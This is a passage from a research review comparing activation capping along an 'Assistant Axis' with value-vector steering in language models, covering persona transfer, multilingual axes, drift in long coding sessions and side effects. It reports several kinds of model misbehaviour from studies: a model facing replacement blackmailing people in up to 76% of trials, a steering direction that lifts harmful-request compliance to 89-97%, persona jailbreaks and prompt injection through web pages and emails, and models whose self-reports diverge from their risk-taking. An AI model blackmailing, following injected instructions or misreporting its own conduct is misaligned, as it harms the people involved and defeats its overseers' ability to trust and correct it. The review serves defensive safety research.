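However, that could happen even if the model has a single concept of assertiveness. An assertive drill sergeant shouts, while an assertive nurse calmly repeats an instruction, so a difference of means computed for each persona captures the shouting or the calm along with the trait. The comparison therefore shows that developers can't assume a vector will transfer, but it doesn't show that the model's underlying concept has changed.

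### A direction for whatever the speaker prefers

The best evidence that characters share something comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B many pairs of tasks and had it choose one from each pair to complete. From these choices they calculated a preference score for each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87.

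The researchers trained this probe only on the Assistant. They then prompted Gemma to play an evil character whose preferences had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.146). The probe's predictions from the evil character's activations had a weak but positive correlation with that character's preferences (+0.243), whereas a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences should have scored about −0.146. For every other character they tried, the probe also predicted preferences better than the Assistant's preferences alone would.

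They also gave the model 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, along with replies that complied. The probe scored the harmless version higher when Gemma was the Assistant and the harmful version higher when it was the evil character. A probe trained on a separate text-encoding model, given the same conversations, scored the harmless version higher both times, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the switch.

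Steering had a much larger effect. The researchers added the direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from the activations for the other's. Across six prompted characters, the model's chance of choosing a task rose from about 5% with the strongest steering against it to about 95% with the strongest steering toward it.

So the direction keeps its effect across these characters, but its meaning depends on the character, just as the meaning of "what I want" depends on who says it. When Gilg and colleagues steered the model along it in open-ended conversation, the evil character seemed to become more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian. If a developer found this direction in the Assistant and strengthened it to improve every character's behaviour, the bad characters would behave worse.

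A vector for a named value such as benevolence may not work this way, because its definition doesn't mention the speaker. When Jin and colleagues told a model to play someone who violated a value, strengthening that value still worked about as often as usual. What transfers across personas may therefore depend on whether a direction represents a particular value or the speaker's approval of whatever the speaker values.

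The evidence for shared preferences is weaker in a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B, where steering had no comparable effect. Probes also barely transferred in either direction between that model's default Assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. The researchers did find transfer between fine-tuned characters in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that small models may represent several characters' preferences in one shared space, while large models can keep them separate. If that is right, the most encouraging results may not hold for the most capable models.

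These experiments are also relevant to retargeting. If one agent with its own goals were behind all the characters, we might expect probes trained on several of them to reveal preferences the characters share. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of such preferences.

### Values held and values requested

Han and colleagues built two kinds of value vector, one with a system prompt such as "you value excitement" and one without. Such a prompt creates a very mild persona, so the two kinds offer a smaller version of the same comparison across personas.

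The unprompted and prompted vectors for a value pointed partly the same way. Steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the unprompted vectors raised scores for the target value by an average of 1.74 points on a questionnaire with a six-point scale, and the prompted vectors raised them by 2.21.

To find out what the prompted and unprompted vectors each contribute, the researchers removed from each vector its overlap with its counterpart. What was left of the unprompted vectors raised questionnaire scores by only 0.47, while what was left of the prompted vectors raised them by 1.62. When the model answered in its own words and a judge scored the answers out of ten, the effects were nearly equal, at 0.48 and 0.52. The prompted vectors' extra strength therefore appears mainly in questionnaire answers.

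The part that the two vectors share seems to represent the value itself. Across the ten values, the shared directions fell roughly into the groups that Schwartz's circle predicts, while the directions in which the vectors differed did not. The part specific to unprompted vectors made replies more varied. When steered towards achievement, replies often used words such as "work" and "project" with the unprompted vector, and "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted one.

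The part specific to prompted vectors is more worrying. Han and colleagues subtracted each unprompted vector from its prompted counterpart and found that the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. They suspected that this common direction represented compliance with instructions. To test this, they added the direction to models given harmful requests and a system prompt encouraging compliance. On one set of requests, the success rate rose from 27.0% to 89.0% for Qwen and from 13.3% to 97.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

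A developer who extracts a benevolence vector by asking a model to play a benevolent person may also extract a tendency to follow the prompt. This might be harmless in the Assistant persona. But if a user has prompted the model to play a criminal, the vector could strengthen both the model's concern for people and its obedience to that prompt. Extracting the vector from unprompted replies avoids much of this problem but makes the vector's effect somewhat weaker.

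### What a role-played character keeps from the Assistant

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found that a role-played character is closer to the Assistant playing a part than to a completely new speaker. This matters because there would be little reason to expect the Assistant's values to carry over to a new speaker. They used sparse autoencoders to find which features were active in Gemma 3 4B while it replied to emotional messages. In some conversations it was the default Assistant, and in others a prompt made it a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy. In a third group, they asked it to write a story about a character with a given emotion.

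The role-played characters kept many of the features associated with the Assistant. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for each of the five speakers, including the dog. In stories, with one exception, the features for the Assistant's habits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples.

Steering showed the same division. The researchers identified six features for the Assistant's habits, such as offering help or asking whether the user has questions. Strengthening five of them changed the Assistant and the role-played characters but not the characters in stories. Editing one of those five would therefore affect the model when it speaks as a janitor, but not a janitor in a story it writes. That may not matter much for a story's dialogue, since a novelist can write a cruel line without being cruel to the reader. It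 matters more if a model slips from talking with a user into narrating a scene that includes them.

Danilov and colleagues describe something like this slip, which they call "Immersive Simulation Mode". Two features near the start of the network were active in most role-play and stories, and weakening them restored the Assistant's detached manner. One feature was active in only 4.3% of ordinary Assistant samples, but in 23% when the user expressed stress. In these cases, the Assistant's replies could become theatrical, with stage directions. In longer conversations, Gemma entered the state at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. The researchers connect this state with the drift that Lu and colleagues measured along the Assistant Axis.

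This makes it more plausible that a value edit would still affect a model that has drifted while talking with a distressed user, because the drifted model might keep many of the Assistant's features. But all four role-played characters were harmless, and the features they kept are mostly habits of speech. The validation feature, which survived best, would have helped least in this report's opening example, because Qwen validated the user's feelings throughout. The number of features present in all five speakers also fell with depth, from 24 at layer 9 to nine at layer 22, so a late edit may be more specific to one character than an early one.

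### Does a model in character believe what it says?

Truth is a convenient concept for studying this problem because researchers can check which statements are true and choose characters who would have been wrong about them. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They collected false statements that each character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, and used probes trained to tell true statements from false ones on the models' activations. On their scale, 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

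One study fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers written in character. The model then identified itself as the character in 98.4% of checks, but its readings for the period's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, and it defended those beliefs 14.2% of the time when challenged. More thorough character training, which used a written description of the character's outlook, moved the readings by 0.124 and led the model to defend the beliefs 62.3% of the time.

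In the model with emergent misalignment, probe readings rose by 0.28 for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible. The truth direction also turned. Probes trained before and after had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, which is an angle of roughly 55 degrees. If a developer pushed the altered model by one unit along the old direction, it would move only about 0.58 units along the new one and about 0.81 units at right angles to it, with effects that nobody had measured. Probes for the ordinary fine-tuned characters stayed close to the original, so how far a direction turns seems to depend on what the training teaches.

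These experiments measure probe readings. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested whether the direction a probe reads also causes the model's answer. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to play a European scholar living in 1500. In character, the models affirmed between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the character. The truth probes' readings on these statements also moved towards "true".

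The character must produce most of the false answers by changing something other than what the model represents as true. Removing the truth directions reduced the character's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

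Ghosh is confident about the effect but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. A model could store the same judgement in several places, or in a form that no single direction captures, and keep using it after one copy is removed. Whatever the mechanism, a developer could have an honesty probe that correctly flags every lie a character tells, yet find that changing the direction it reads leaves most of the lies in place.

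Ghosh found that probe readings follow the character, and the results of Sturgeon and colleagues partly agree. They found that playing a character raised the readings for its beliefs relative to falsehoods the character would have rejected, and under prompting this held for all 15 characters. They call role-play shallow because the model's overall representation of what is true hardly changed. They also took their readings at the end of each statement in the user's message, before the model began to answer, when there may be less of the character to detect.

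### Steering what a model reports without changing what it does

A value edit could fail in a similar way by changing only how the model describes itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in four open-weight models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They built steering vectors in nine ways and applied each at the same strength while the model filled in risk questionnaires and while it did risk-taking tasks.

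Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taking or cautious personality changed questionnaire answers more than random directions did in 31 of 40 combinations of vector, model and questionnaire. They changed behaviour more than random directions did in none of the 40 combinations tested for behaviour. Vectors built from the model's own choices in the tasks changed behaviour more than random directions did in all 16 tests, but did not change the questionnaire answers.

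Vectors built from direct instructions about the task seemed to affect both weakly. After the researchers removed 12 directions associated with particular wording, mostly words for quantities, these vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for the vectors built from the model's own choices.

The researchers then combined a vector that changed the model's behaviour with one that changed its self-reports. When both vectors pointed the same way, the model's reported and actual risk-taking both shifted in that direction in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report vector, the two shifted in opposite directions in 77.4% of cases. It is therefore fairly easy to make a model that calls itself cautious but takes risks, and a developer who checked a value edit only with a questionnaire would not notice.

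This casts some doubt on the largest gains that Han and colleagues reported, since those came from a questionnaire about what the model is like. But their vectors also affected behaviour. On a benchmark that scores power-seeking and ethical violations, steering towards power increased both and steering towards benevolence reduced both. Zhang and colleagues likewise built vectors from abstract discussion of values, and these still changed which of two described actions a model chose, although choosing between descriptions may be closer to filling in a questionnaire than to doing a task. Risk-taking is also only one trait, and a model's words and actions may differ more on it than on other traits.

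*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes steering a model towards altruism or forgiveness while it played games such as the Dictator Game, in which a player decides how much money to share. The study measured the amount the model gave and, separately, how altruistic its reply sounded. Steering changed both the model's decisions and the reasons it gave for them, but the two sometimes diverged. The vectors for how the model itself behaves were partly distinct from those for how it expects others to behave. A vector extracted from text about kind people might therefore do more to make a model expect kindness from others than to make it act kindly.

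Gilg and colleagues' preference vector fits this pattern well. They built it from the model's choices, and it controlled choices in every character they steered. The lesson for someone editing values is to extract a vector from decisions rather than descriptions where possible, and to test it on decisions too.

### Evidence that some directions do govern choices

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment that rules out the possibility that steering produces these results mostly through language, with the vector changing the model's words and the words shaping its later choices. They built a vector for valence, meaning how good or bad a state is, by contrasting short passages about states such as contentment and relief with passages about states such as distress and dread.

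In each session, the model "visited" two zones with meaningless labels, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about every visit. It then chose which zone to continue in. The model wrote all the passages without any steering. The researchers next had it process the finished text again and added the valence vector only during the passages about one zone, $S$, and not during those about the other, $U$. They switched the steering off before the choice. The text was identical in every condition, so the only difference was in the information that the model had stored while reading. They measured the model's preference for the steered zone as

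$$m = \log p_S - \log p_U$$

where $p_S$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities of choosing each zone, and compared $m$ with and without steering.

The model favoured the steered zone more as steering became more positive, and favoured the other zone when steering was negative. The effect was clear in five of the seven models. In those five, it reversed when the researchers asked which zone to avoid, as expected if steering made the model treat the zone as good or bad. Vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as indoors and outdoors, had smaller effects. So at least one evaluative direction can change a model's decisions while the text of the conversation stays the same.

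The effect also didn't depend much on who visited. In three models, the researchers rewrote the passages to describe visits by someone called Maya, and steering those passages moved the model's own choice about as much as before. It also changed the model's predictions about a person who had never been to either zone. The model seems to have stored the valence as a property of the place instead of the speaker, which is what someone would want from an edit meant to work in every character. However, Berg and Kaiser didn't have the models play different characters, so it is still a guess that such an edit would work across them.

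They also traced when the effect appears, using versions of OLMo 2 32B saved at different stages of training. The valence direction was already present in the pre-trained model and barely changed afterwards. At first it had almost no effect on choices, and most of the effect appeared during preference training. A direction can keep its meaning through training while its influence on decisions changes greatly. Preference training also helps form the Assistant, so a model might lose the link between values and choices when it leaves that character. However, preference training changes much else, and the evidence on when the effect appears comes from one family of models.

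### Which intervention should come first

The findings are mixed but fairly favourable to editing values when a prompt sets the character. Some directions keep their effect, although a trait vector may need adjusting and a preference vector promotes whatever the current character prefers. The findings are much less favourable when harmful fine-tuning has changed the model. Emergent misalignment rotated the truth direction by about 55 degrees, and preferences did not transfer to a model fine-tuned to be sadistic.

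During development, it therefore makes sense to finish fine-tuning, check that the Assistant persona is intact, and only then extract value vectors from that version of the model. Vectors extracted earlier could point the wrong way after a bad training run, and extracting them again takes little compute compared with training. If the persona is not intact, training on ordinary good examples may restore it, as Tagade and colleagues found. A value vector extracted after that would at least come from the character that users will meet.

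The same order seems sensible while the model runs. If activation capping keeps the model near the Assistant, a value vector acts under roughly the conditions in which it was tested. A developer could also switch the vector off whenever the model's position on the Assistant Axis falls too low, to avoid strengthening another character's wishes. None of these studies combined a cap with a value vector, so how well the two would work together is unknown.

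Within a single pass through the network, however, the cap should come after the value vector. Suppose an activation's projection onto the Assistant Axis is 1.2, the minimum is 1, and adding the value vector lowers the projection by 0.5. If the cap comes first, it does nothing, and the vector then lowers the projection to 0.7, below the minimum. If the vector comes first, the cap raises the projection from 0.7 to 1 and keeps the vector's changes at right angles to the axis. The vector would probably come first by default, because value vectors tend to work best in the middle layers and the best caps were in deeper layers.

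Developers who want their model to play many characters, for fiction or games, can't rely on a cap as much. They could extract a direction for each value under several characters and keep only what those directions share, much as Han and colleagues did with prompted and unprompted values. They would still have to test the shared direction on decisions the model makes as characters they hadn't used in the extraction, including some unpleasant ones.

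## How well each intervention holds across languages, long sessions and agent tasks

An intervention calibrated on short English exchanges can fail in other languages, long sessions or agent tasks because its direction no longer fits, its strength is wrong, or its effects build up over time.

### The Assistant in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues extracted the Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B, using translated role prompts and questions. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, averaging 0.743. Two independent Swahili runs agreed at 0.886, so noise accounts for only a small part of the difference between Swahili and English.

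Languages with more text on the web, estimated from their share of pages in the public web archive Common Crawl, tended to have axes closer to the English one. The rank correlation between that share and similarity to the English axis was 0.774, where 1 would mean the two orderings match exactly.

| Share of web pages | Average similarity to the English axis | Role-play replies that fully took on the role |
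|---|---|---|
| Over 1% (11 languages) | 0.846 | 82% |
| 0.1% to 1% (10 languages) | 0.777 | 68% |
| Under 0.1% (9 languages) | 0.577 | 38% |

The last column does not seem to explain the middle one. The researchers used only replies that fully took on a role, which left much less material for the rarer languages, but the correlation stayed at 0.774 when they kept every reply. The amount of web text also predicted how similar the axes were better than closeness to English vocabulary did.

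The axes still have a good deal in common. Yoo and colleagues estimated which words each axis makes the model more likely to write. In 26 of the 31 languages, the best match was "recommendations" or "policies", words that sound like an assistant.

Chinese is the main exception to the pattern. Its axis has a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one, even though Chinese web text is plentiful and Qwen's Chinese developer probably trained the model on even more of it. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese Assistant may have an extra rule-following component. If so, more training text would not necessarily make the axes more similar, because developers can give the Assistant a somewhat different character in each language.

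### Why an English cap would act on ordinary replies

Whether the cap acts depends on an activation's projection onto the axis, which in turn depends on the activation's length and on its angle $\theta$ to the axis:

$$h \cdot v = \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta$$

In languages with less web text, Qwen's average default activation tends to be shorter and to point in a direction less like the English one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cap enforces a minimum projection of 8 onto the axis. An English default activation with length 10 and a cosine of 0.9 with the axis projects to 9, so the cap doesn't change it. A default activation in another language with length 9 and a cosine of 0.7 projects to 6.3, so the cap would add 1.7 even though the model was behaving normally.

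Yoo and colleagues found this kind of shortfall in all 30 other languages, and it was generally larger in those with less web text. They didn't test the cap in those languages, so its effect on the replies is unknown. The two clues about that effect conflict.

In an extra experiment, Lu and colleagues capped along the first principal component of their role vectors instead of the axis. The two directions had a similarity above 0.71, roughly the same as the similarity between the English axis and the average language's own axis. Capping along the component was worse at preventing persona-based jailbreaks and damaged the models' abilities more. A direction that only approximates the right axis can therefore make a noticeably worse cap.

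The other clue is more encouraging. Yoo and colleagues sent Qwen 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, with a jailbreak that told it to play an amoral chatbot. Without steering, Qwen gave useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Steering towards the Assistant reduced that share to 22.9% at the highest strength, and steering away from the Assistant raised it to 57.7%.

Using a language's own axis instead of the English one made little difference. Steering away from the Assistant produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often with the language's own axis than with the English axis. Steering towards the Assistant produced less harmful help with the language's own axis at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant at only one strength, where it was 1.8 points. These are averages over nine languages and could hide larger differences in Swahili. Still, the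 English axis seems to transfer fairly well, and the bigger problem is the English minimum.

A developer could set a separate minimum for each language so the cap would alter fewer ordinary replies, but this would also preserve whatever is weaker about the Assistant in that language. Qwen's default state in rarer languages is already closer to the role-playing end of the English axis. In the eight languages where the distance between harmful replies and the default state was measurable, it tended to be smaller for the rarer languages. A minimum low enough to leave normal Swahili replies alone might therefore let many harmful ones through.

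### Measuring drift in long coding sessions

Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations kept models close to the Assistant, but their conversations had at most 15 turns. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 real, donated sessions, some with thousands of steps. Most were software work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI.

The researchers copied the conversation at a chosen point, asked an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy, because asking the question in the session itself would have changed the session. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length, to separate the effect of the session's content from the effect of its length.

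The main questions asked the model about itself, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed personal preferences got 3, and one that just picked Python got 0. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83.

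Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 steps, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither a model's developer nor whether it reasons before answering predicted the size of the gap. Newer models vary just as much. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01. A Claude model wrote the session's replies, which complicates the comparison because models from other developers were continuing a transcript written by another developer's model.

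As in Lu and colleagues' data, the change was less gradual than "drift" suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a clear gap after a single step, and Sonnet 4.6 had one by step 25. Shuffled sessions and unrelated real sessions had about the same effect as the original. Apparently, the presence of real work changes the model's manner, and the history of a particular session matters little.

This may be why summarizing the conversation doesn't help, since the summary still describes real work. When a session gets too long for the model, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, which developers call compaction. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03, within the 0.08 margin that the researchers had chosen to count as no change.

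The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165, another gave it −0.116, and the consensus of five judges was 0.037, about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed on which of the four models in that comparison drifted more. Some models seem to change their manner a lot and others hardly at all, but a small gap is weak evidence of change.

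### Does restoring the manner restore safe conduct?

Ding and colleagues tested a remedy that adds one exchange of about 78 tokens after the session. The exchange reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about its relationship with the user, then demonstrates a terse reply to a coding request. This raised nearly every model's score to almost the maximum. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average rose from 1.54 to 2.91, and the effect lasted for at least 100 further messages.

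The reminder seems like a very easy alternative to activation capping, but the test is partly circular because the reminder says that the model has no preferences and the test questions are about its preferences. A high score shows that the model still follows the instruction, which is useful, but not that anything else about the Assistant has returned. An exchange with the same structure about unit conversions, which didn't mention identity, raised the score to 2.00.

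The same exchange about unit conversions worked about as well as the reminder in a more practical test, where the model had to produce output in strict formats that the reminder had not demonstrated. The model succeeded 82.1% of the time with no reminder, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the unit conversions. Any brief, orderly exchange seems to help the model follow formatting instructions.

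None of these tests measured whether the model would help with something harmful, and the judge's score may not be a good substitute for such a test. Lu and colleagues linked harmful answers to a model's position on the published axis. When Ding and colleagues used that axis to steer Qwen 3 32B towards the Assistant after a long session, its position recovered, but its score for sounding like an assistant fell by 0.24. Ding and colleagues steered only one layer, so a cap over several layers might do better.

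A model that says it likes Python is probably no more dangerous than one that doesn't. Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 even after filler text, so it had little of this manner to lose, but that is no reason to call it unsafe. Testing whether a reminder protects users would require putting harmful requests into the copied sessions, with and without the reminder, and comparing the answers.

### When repeated pushes add up

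Steering a model at every token can make its text break down in long conversations, because later tokens draw on the stored results of earlier ones and the effects accumulate.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering became less effective over 20 turns in Qwen3 8B. With ordinary difference-of-means steering, the share of replies that were both fluent and about the intended concept fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got stuck repeating itself. With a newer steering method, the share fell from 93% to 80%. A plain system prompt also became less effective, with the share falling from 91% to 71%.

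Steering can also weaken as the context gets longer. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), ordinary steering vectors made a model put its replies in quotation marks when the context was under about 2,000 tokens, but at 16,000 tokens one method worked less than half as often. By contrast, steering in *VERS* (2026) removed at least 99% of a reasoning model's expressed doubt up to the 50th paragraph of an answer. This method added its vector only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer, which may be why it neither faded nor made the text incoherent.

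Steering less often also helped with values. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares steering every token towards honesty or compassion with steering only the tokens whose projection is below a threshold. In conversations of five to ten turns, steering every token caused a lot of repetition, while the selective methods caused much less and still kept the model honest or compassionate.

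Activation capping is selective in the same way, so it should hold up relatively well in long English conversations. It would lose that advantage in a language where ordinary replies fall below the minimum, because it would be pushing much of the time. For this problem, how often a method pushes may matter more than whether its direction represents a character or a value.

### Changing how far an agent trusts others

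Agents pose a different problem because they act on text from many sources. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that controls how much an assistant trusts its user. They define trust as willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. A trusting assistant relies on a user's report that a step is finished, while a distrustful one helps in a way that doesn't depend on the report.

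A trust direction was trained on 2,000 generated conversations, each with a trusting and a distrustful reply that both completed the request. Training kept the model's weights fixed and learned one vector per layer, so that adding the vectors made the trusting reply more likely and subtracting them made the distrustful one more likely. Versions trained in English, Chinese, Spanish and French had similarities between 0.56 and 0.64, so the trust direction also varies with language.

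The agent tests covered six models and three sets of tasks. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful. In AgentDojo, the user is honest but a web page or email contains a malicious instruction, an attack called prompt injection. In Agentic Misalignment, the model learns that someone is about to replace or restrict it and can respond with blackmail or leaks.

Lowering trust reduced harmful behaviour in all three models. At the highest strength, Llama 3.1 70B's score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 25.5% to 11.2%, and the success rate of prompt injections against Qwen3.5 27B fell from 33.6% to 7.1%. Part of the reduction came from models doing less on all tasks, including harmless ones. OLMo 3 7B's harmful score fell from 8.4% to 1.7%, but its score on matching harmless tasks also fell, from 30.3% to 7.2%. At half strength, Qwen3.5 27B lost only about one point on harmless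 tasks, while the injection success rate fell to 20.8%.

Protection against prompt injections depended on where the researchers applied the vectors. Steering only the user's messages didn't make attacks less successful, and on Qwen3.5 9B it raised their success rate from 14.3% to 21.2%. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that a model that trusts its user less may rely more on the web pages and emails it reads. Lowering trust in those sources as well solved the problem.

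With the direct edit, a developer could leave trust high for a verified user and lower it for web pages, because the vectors act on whichever text the developer adds them to. Capping the Assistant Axis does not offer this control. It keeps the whole model in character, but a perfectly helpful Assistant might still follow an instruction that appears to come from its user.

Trust had a less predictable effect when nobody asked the model for anything harmful. Lowering it reduced Qwen3.5 27B's blackmail rate from 76% to 8% or less in three versions of the scenario, but raising it didn't consistently increase blackmail. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that trust mainly determines whether a model does what others ask. Lowering trust might have reduced blackmail by making the model treat the emails it had read as less reliable, or just by making it more cautious.

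### Five traits with one main effect

A vector may also change something other than the trait it is named for. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors for five traits in Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, unlike any of the models Lu and colleagues used. Yap tested the model as an agent in 50 situations, with the ability to search the web, run code, edit files or ask the user for help.

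Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls asked the user for help. The autonomy vector cut these calls from 1.04 to 0.12 per situation and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. But all five vectors, including the one for deference, made the model ask for help less often. Yap concludes that they mainly act on a single "agency" axis, which runs from deferring to the user to acting alone, even though the vectors are nearly perpendicular.

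The conclusion is a little stronger than the measurements support. Yap counted the model as autonomous whenever it didn't ask the user anything, even if it did nothing. The persistence and risk vectors increased this measure the most, but they mostly suppressed activity. The deference vector came partly from examples of following instructions literally, which may well lead to fewer questions. The autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors did replace questions with actions, so the shared effect is real for those three.

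This is still worrying for developers, because strengthening deference to make an agent safer could make it consult people less. Adding the autonomy vector while the model processed the prompt had a detectable effect, but adding it only while the model generated its response did not. An edit applied only to the model's own words could therefore miss the point at which the model selects an action.

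In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) propose comparing each vector with one for a rival value, which is a good check for this kind of mix-up. They built vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. In three models, either vector changed the amounts of Kantian and utilitarian reasoning about equally, and the two vectors sometimes produced identical answers. Asking for one framework in the prompt easily separated the two kinds of reasoning. The vectors mostly represented a request to apply some ethical framework rather than a specific one.

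Few of the value edits in this report have been tested this way. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, for instance, an altruism vector raised the average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, but a vector for fairness or for pleasing others might have had the same effect.

### No direct comparison yet

No published study appears to have compared persona stabilization and value editing on the same model with the same tests. Lasnier and colleagues found that directions for refusal and flattery did not reproduce the effect of their trust vectors, but they did not try the Assistant Axis.

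The two interventions come closest to a shared setting in conversations between Llama 3.3 70B and a distressed user. Lu and colleagues capped the model's activations in one such conversation, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes steering it towards compassion in others. However, the model was failing in opposite ways. In the steering conversations, it had been prompted to be dismissive, so more compassion was the obvious remedy. In Lu and colleagues' conversation, it was already warm enough to endorse the user's wish to leave the world behind, and a compassion vector might have made that worse.

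A fair comparison would not be hard to set up. Both strategies can use the same operation, a minimum projection over the same layers, with the Assistant Axis in one case and a value vector in the other. Researchers could adjust the two interventions so that they affect ordinary tasks equally, then test both in several languages, over long conversations and against prompt injections. The tests would need to cover both excessive coldness and excessive warmth, because testing only one kind of failure would favour whichever direction opposes it.

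## What each intervention costs in capability and safety

To compare a cap with a value vector at the same level of side effects, researchers would first have to decide which side effects to count. Steering can make a model less capable, so that it makes arithmetic errors or fails to recall facts. It can make the text less coherent, with repeated sentences or replies that never end. It can also unintentionally change safety behaviour, such as whether the model refuses to help someone build a bomb.

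In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé used steering to make models less likely to refuse harmless requests, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. They then tested whether the steered models still refused plainly harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak. Most of the methods left knowledge and arithmetic scores nearly unchanged and largely preserved refusals of harmful requests made without a jailbreak, but the steered models were easier to jailbreak. Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, likewise found that steering for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusals.

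### What an exam can't detect

Many studies of steering check for damage with MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions include no harmful requests. A model that has stopped refusing such requests can still answer questions about chemistry or law correctly, so a stable MMLU score is almost no evidence that refusals are intact.

A benchmark score is incomplete evidence about capability. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal. For each, Raj picked the strength with the largest effect that kept score drops on MMLU and two similar tests within a set limit, then tested that setting on new questions. The effect on behaviour carried over almost exactly, but with a limit of 3 percentage points, only 44 of 55 settings stayed within it. Some of the 11 failures may be chance, because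 Raj required even the pessimistic end of the statistical uncertainty to meet the limit.

The same settings lowered scores on GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, by an average of 10.24 points. Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions, and 14 of the 56 individual results clearly showed a decline, so the average is better evidence than any single result. A likely reason for the difference is that mathematics problems take many steps. If steering spoiled 1% of steps, scores would fall by about 1 point on one-step questions and nearly 10 points on ten-step questions.

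Lu and colleagues found that capping caused no loss on four tests, including GSM8K, which is stronger evidence than an MMLU score alone. But they chose their settings using the same tests, and 11 of Raj's 55 settings failed on new questions.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss failures in free text. When Raj's models wrote full replies, steering either towards or away from hallucination raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4. Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to finish a reply within 4,096 tokens.

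### Side effects are common and hard to guess

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others. They listed 67 behaviours, from concision to detecting harmful intent, and built working steering vectors for about 50 of them in each of three models. A judging model then scored every steered reply for all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4.

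Between a third and a half of the pairs showed a side effect, or 22 to 33 other behaviours for each vector. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for a random direction. Much of this is probably harmless, because a single pattern, in which the model becomes more expansive or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

Cosine similarity between two steering vectors can't reliably predict side effects, because it is the same in both directions and side effects often aren't. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict its effect on refusals. For example, a benevolence vector at right angles to the refusal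 direction could still make a model refuse less.

Ong and colleagues had more success by estimating how a vector's effect travels through the later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. When their method flagged a side effect, it correctly predicted whether it would be an increase or a decrease 68% to 78% of the time. These predictions could help a developer decide what to test first. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes a way to reduce side effects by looking for the least disruptive change that still produces a chosen amount of steering.

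### An audit of preventative steering

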